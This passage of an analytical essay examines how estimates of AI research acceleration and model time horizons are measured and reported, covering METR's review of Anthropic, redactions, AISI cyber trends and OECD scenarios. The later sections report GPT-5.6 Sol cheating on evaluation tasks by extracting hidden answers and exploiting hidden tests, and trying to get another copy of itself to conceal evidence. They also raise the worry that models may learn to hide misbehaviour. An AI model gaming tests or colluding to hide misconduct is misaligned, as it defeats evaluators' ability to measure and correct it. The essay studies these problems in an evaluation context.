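Even a real fourfold gain across all of a researcher's work wouldn't make AI progress four times faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that its fourfold gain produced less than a doubling of progress, and that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. It didn't publish the formula, but a common assumption is that progress rises with a fixed power of research effort:

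speed of progress = (productivity gain)^e.

If a gain of 40 times doubles progress, e is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. Here is what that implies for other gains:

| Productivity gain | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times (April survey) | 1.3 times |
| 8 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times (October polls) | 1.6 times |
| 40 times | 2 times |

On this calculation, large polling errors change the estimate fairly little. Reducing the October answer from 12 times to 8, for example, lowers the speed of progress only from 1.6 to 1.5. But the exponent is very uncertain. If a 20-fold gain were enough to double progress, the October polls would imply a speed of about 1.8.

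The table also helps explain how people who saw AI transforming their daily work could still report that it hadn't doubled research progress. Forecasters who expected a modest effect may have had a similar relationship in mind. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate was much higher, although it compares the present with 2024 and 2025, when AI was already helping a little.

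### Would a feedback loop keep accelerating?

A simple growth model shows what would have to be true for the loop to sustain itself. Let A be the level of AI technology and U the productivity gain that AI gives researchers. Progress rises with U, but research also becomes harder as A rises:

speed of progress = k × U^e × A^(−b),

where k is a constant and b measures how quickly research gets harder. If U grows in proportion to A^c, then

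speed of progress = k × A^(ec − b).

Progress keeps accelerating if ec is greater than b, meaning that each advance helps researchers more than it makes the next one harder. If ec is smaller than b, progress slows down, even though AI helps more and more.

No public data give reliable values for c or b. The staff polls suggest that U is growing quickly, but with an e of 0.19, each doubling of U makes progress only 14% faster. Increasing the gain from 12 times to 40 times would take 1.7 doublings. If the gain really doubled between Mythos 5 and the October polls, and kept doubling as quickly, that increase would take less than a year, provided research got no harder. This calculation is only an illustration, because it relies on the polls METR distrusts.

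METR looked for limits on progress in algorithms, computing power and data. It found none that would stop progress within 12 months, according to Infobae, but it had changed its mind about these limits several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the details.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in a review, published in May, of the company's February 2026 risk report. The review agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report's evidence didn't justify this conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.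 METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report depended heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration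 by a factor of 1.97.

An acceleration of 1.97 is indeed less than 2, but readers of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

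### The November assessment

METR published that review together with a much larger study. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the scores of unreleased models.

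METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but was very uncertain about this. It also thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

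This last point fits Anthropic's account from April. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that made Mythos Preview better than expected, and concluded that they had worked without significant help from AI. METR's 80% refers to the situation six months later. Both could be right if AI's contribution grew during 2026.

If AI's contribution grew, however, the 1.9 is harder to interpret, because it comes from a single slope for the whole year since October 2025. Suppose other factors added 60% to the old pace at the start of that year and AI added 10%. If the other factors kept their effect and now account for only 20% of the acceleration, AI must be adding 240%, and Anthropic is now moving at four times its old pace. That is outside even METR's range, so the other factors' effect has probably faded, or AI's share is smaller than 80%. These starting figures are invented, but an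 analyst could do the same check with Anthropic's real ones.

METR gave several reasons why its estimate might be wrong. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German copy of the first part of the assessment, lists them:

| The true acceleration may be higher because | The true acceleration may be lower because |
|---|---|
| Some growth rates have recently risen further | Factors other than AI may explain more of the progress |
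| Automating more research tasks could speed up progress again | The AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check |
| The AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world impact | Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow |

An unusually slow starting period would have a large effect on the estimate. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than METR measured, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The concern about easily checked tasks affects how to interpret the estimate. Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google suggests that benchmark scores can rise much faster than success at real research, and the AECI could have the same problem.

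METR's independence had limits. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and important intermediate measurements. METR accepted no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR and Anthropic had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

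Because of these problems, a reader can't repeat the most important step, which is deciding how much of the acceleration AI caused. The problems don't show that the estimate is biased in a particular direction, since the redacted evidence might have supported a higher or a lower figure.

### Applying the threshold

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the acceleration that AI caused. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the simplest calculation adds that share to the old pace:

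1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Another way is to divide the current pace by what it would be today without AI. Other factors account for the remaining 20% of the increase, so without AI the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, and

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

The policy concerns AI's contribution to the pace of progress, which could mean either. The two versions diverge as the overall acceleration gets larger.

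| Overall acceleration | AI's share added to the old pace | Current pace divided by pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The middle estimates are below the threshold of 2 and the top ones are above it, so METR's data don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. Reaching 2 would take an overall acceleration of 2.25 with the first calculation and 2.67 with the second. If we treat the upper half of METR's interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is about 20% with the first calculation and 4% with the second.

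AI's share of the acceleration matters just as much. With the first calculation, the chance is about 40% if AI caused all of the acceleration and about 1% if AI caused half. All these percentages are probably too extreme, because the interval METR gives leaves out most of METR's uncertainty about the index and the baseline.

The baseline is also ambiguous, since AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers a little in 2024 and 2025. If it made them 10% faster in those years, the second calculation gives about 1.7 instead of 1.6, because removing AI now would also remove the help they had then.

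### Three readings of the same evidence

In April, Anthropic concluded that it hadn't crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The calculation above still slightly favours that conclusion if the threshold means exactly a doubling caused by AI. But several of the company's reasons have weakened since. Its researchers had made the advances behind Mythos Preview with older models, but the acceleration has now lasted through several more models, and the productivity gains that staff report have tripled.

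Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the assessment team, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The policy's wording gives her some support. The threshold is a "dramatic acceleration", with a doubling mentioned only as an example, so an AI contribution of 1.7 might be enough. Anthropic also designed the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme. If the company waits until it is sure the factor is above 2, it will probably have missed that early stage.

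Sceptics can accept all of METR's measurements and still doubt that AI research has sped up much. The index covers well-specified tasks, the old pace may have been unusually slow, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Sceptics can also object that METR's 80% is a guess based on evidence nobody else is allowed to examine. These objections are strongest against the claim that a self-sustaining loop has begun, since a single year of faster progress can't establish that. They are weaker against the more modest claim that AI now helps substantially, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and most of the people who saw the private data came to believe the acceleration was real.

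Some of the disagreement between Anthropic and Cotra comes from timing and, it seems, from different standards, rather than from different views of how fast the models are improving. Anthropic's last published assessment covers the models it had in the summer, while METR's estimate is for October and includes newer ones. Anthropic also looks for a factor of 2, while Cotra looks for a dramatic acceleration.

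In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to measure. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too and increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for hiding how much of the acceleration came from AI in each part of the year.

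McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. To settle the question, the company would have to state which period it uses as a baseline and whether an AI contribution of 1.7 counts as dramatic. It could do both without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

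## Reporting a disagreement that remains

Anthropic and its critics may still disagree after the company publishes its analysis, and anyone writing about them will then have to report an unresolved disagreement. One figure with an interval is enough when the disputed assumptions hardly change the result. In November 2025, for example, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Seven months later, METR couldn't give a single figure with an interval for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

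### Three values for one model

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

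METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways and published all of them. Each value is the answer to a different question.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | How long a task does Sol complete within the rules, given that it sometimes cheats? |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | How long a task could Sol complete if it never cheated? |
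| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How long a task can Sol get past the scoring by any means? |

A company deciding what work to give Sol needs the answer to the top question, because a faked result is useless to it. Someone worried about what Sol could do if it stopped cheating needs the answer to the middle one. But discarding the runs in which Sol cheated gives the right answer only if Sol cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on those it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval is very wide. The highest value is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

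An invented example shows how the scoring rule can change a horizon so much. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model's success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's does, those rates imply horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours. Slightly more than doubling the success rate therefore makes the horizon 17 times as long.

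METR considers none of Sol's three values robust. Publishing only 11.3 hours would have hidden this, because that number looks ordinary. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. Readings that far apart would make anyone doubt the scale. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported the highest and lowest values along with METR's warning.

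### A horizon of at least 16 hours

METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours," is a lower bound. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of the model in March 2026 and gave a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's results above 16 hours are unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long or longer.

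The bound is easy to misread even in its full form. Since the interval starts at 8.5 hours, METR can't have been 95% sure that the true horizon was above 16 hours. It seems to have meant that its central estimate was beyond the reliable range. An analyst who needs a cautious lower limit should use 8.5 hours.

People also dropped the words "at least". Marcus, trying to calm the panic over the result, wrote that the length of tasks was "up to sixteen hours now", which turns a minimum into a maximum. Transformer ranked Sol's 11.3 hours below Mythos Preview. That ranking may be right, but Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours overlaps most of Mythos Preview's, and it reverses under either of the other scoring rules.

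A bound avoids false precision, but readers can't use it to measure growth. If the next model METR tests also gets "at least 16 hours", they won't know whether it is slightly better than Mythos Preview or ten times better.

### A trend that may have changed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one.

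Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports all of this and concludes that it is too early to tell whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

This is a good way to report a trend, because readers can see the estimate, its revision and the results that don't fit. AISI also checked how much the 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is narrow, but it only reflects the models AISI had already tested. The estimate from three months earlier was far outside it, and the next two models didn't fit the trend.

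The warning matters more because AISI was running out of hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 always solved five and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens.

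Readers who saw only part of this history could easily be misled. The UK government publicised the eight-month figure, but AISI at first kept its February revision internal, so people relying on the public figure may have planned for much slower growth than AISI expected. CyberScoop included AISI's warning that the jump might be isolated, but Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore’s Law* (2026) opened by calling the trend "a fundamental shift in the physics of technological risk".

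### Scenarios without probabilities

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for readers in more than 30 countries, presents four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and describes all of them as plausible. The scenarios come from a paper by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the length of software task that AI would complete half the time in each scenario.

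| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Horizon in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at about twice its 2025 level | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
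| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The days in the table are 24 hours long, so 24 days means about 576 hours of human work, or more than three months at a full-time job. A reader who assumed eight-hour days would underestimate the forecast by two-thirds.

The OECD paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios, on the grounds that the evidence is too weak to support them. An official could complain that a range from stagnation to AI that outperforms people can't guide any decision. The experts consulted for the paper mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios, although they considered a much wider range plausible. Bengio and colleagues left these expectations out of their summary of the scenarios, so their readers have less reason to think the extremes are less likely than the middle.

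Bengio and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is happening, such as results on real-world tasks. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* similarly describes scenarios as a way to find a course of action that can withstand a range of futures, not as predictions. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommends using scenarios to stress-test policies.

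This works well for measures that make sense in every scenario, such as building better tests. It works less well for expensive measures that pay off in only one scenario. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the probability of acceleration is above 5%. The scenarios don't give that probability, but an official can ask experts whether it is above 5%, which is easier than asking for a full forecast.

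Scenarios also need updating. The OECD's scenarios use information up to October 2025, when the longest 50% horizon available was 137 minutes. By the time they were published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, three times the level at which the stall scenario has progress stopping. Even the slowest trend fitted to METR's past results reaches 44 hours in February 2027, close to what "progress slows" implies for mid-2030. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the table shows. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate group for a stall.

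The top of the range is just as uncertain. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the most advanced scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, and in 2034 if each took only 3% less.

### What to put in the report

Whichever form an analyst chooses, readers need the same few facts to judge the result. The table lists them, filled in for GPT-5.6 Sol.

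| What to state | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| The quantity | 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks, June 2026 |
| The disputed assumption | How to score runs in which the model cheated |
| The estimate under each assumption | 11.3 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours without them, over 270 hours if they count as successes |
| The preferred estimate, with reasons | METR trusts none of the three. It thinks Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models, because of other benchmark scores and the long-term trend |
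| Who produced it, and their interests | METR, a non-profit that needs access to companies' models. OpenAI, which sells Sol, supplied the other scores |
| What they withheld | Technical details under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| What would count against it | Sol honestly solves most of the long tasks on which it cheated, after METR has closed the loopholes |

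METR's preferred estimate is a judgement, not one of its three numbers. That is reasonable here, but readers who need a number to compare Sol with other models should use 11.3 hours, because METR scores other models' cheating the same way. That figure could be too low if Sol could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating. The choices METR varied in its sensitivity tests on Opus 4.6, such as which tasks to include, could also change Sol's horizon.

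Knowing who supplied the evidence helps readers decide how far to trust it. OpenAI announced that Sol came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several kinds of test. A company selling a model has little reason to invent a result slightly behind a competitor's, so the score supports METR's judgement. But OpenAI benefits when evaluators find, as METR did, that Sol is below the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A general index is also weak evidence about whether a model can automate AI research.

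METR says that OpenAI's review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A report should disclose such a right even when nobody has used it. Anthropic's redactions show how much a company can remove when it uses one.

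One option is the test in the table's last row, which would address the disputed assumption directly by showing whether Sol cheated on tasks it could have solved anyway. If Sol solved most of the repaired tasks, 11.3 hours would be too low, while if it failed most of them, the case for 71 hours or more would be much weaker. METR could run this test without longer tasks, but would need them to measure a 71-hour horizon precisely.

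### Choosing the rule and the test in advance

METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure when it tested Sol, so it could not have chosen the rule to get 11.3 hours. Without such a rule, an evaluator could have published 270 hours to show rapid progress or 11.3 hours to reassure people. The two figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is 13 to 20 months of progress at the doubling times METR estimated from models since 2024 and since 2023.

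A rule chosen in advance still leaves room for judgement. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and then several people review them and decide whether to change the scores. METR could reduce the risk of bias by having reviewers make those decisions before anyone calculates the horizon. It should also settle the tasks' wording beforehand, because it thinks instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

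Choosing the deciding observation in advance stops both sides from claiming every new result as support. After AISI's next strong result, for example, one person could call it another isolated jump and the other could call it proof of a faster trend. To prevent this, they could calculate beforehand what each expects. One might think that the cyber horizon will keep doubling every 4.7 months from its new, higher level, while the other thinks it now doubles every three months.

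| Time after the jump | Growth if it was isolated | Growth if the trend is faster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 4-fold |
| 12 months | 5.9-fold | 16-fold |

After six months, the forecasts differ by a factor of 1.7. If models typically land within a factor of 1.4 of their trend, a single new model couldn't settle which forecast is right. After a year, the forecasts differ by a factor of 2.7, and several models together should settle it. Mythos Preview already solves all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI needs longer ones before it can make this comparison, and it is developing harder tests.

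Marcus, for example, predicted that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that measures how much online work AI can do. Anyone can check this prediction, but he didn't say how a higher score would change his view. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did state how much the answer to each question would change their estimates of the risk.

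Some observations can't settle a dispute even if people choose them beforehand. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggests the company would also notice something worse. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to hide it. This concern is reasonable, since Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Still, a sceptic could object that METR has found a reason to worry whatever happens, and evaluators can't tell from a falling rate of misbehaviour whether a model is safer or more secretive. METR thinks telling the two apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems, so a report that a new model behaves better should state whether the evaluators had that access.
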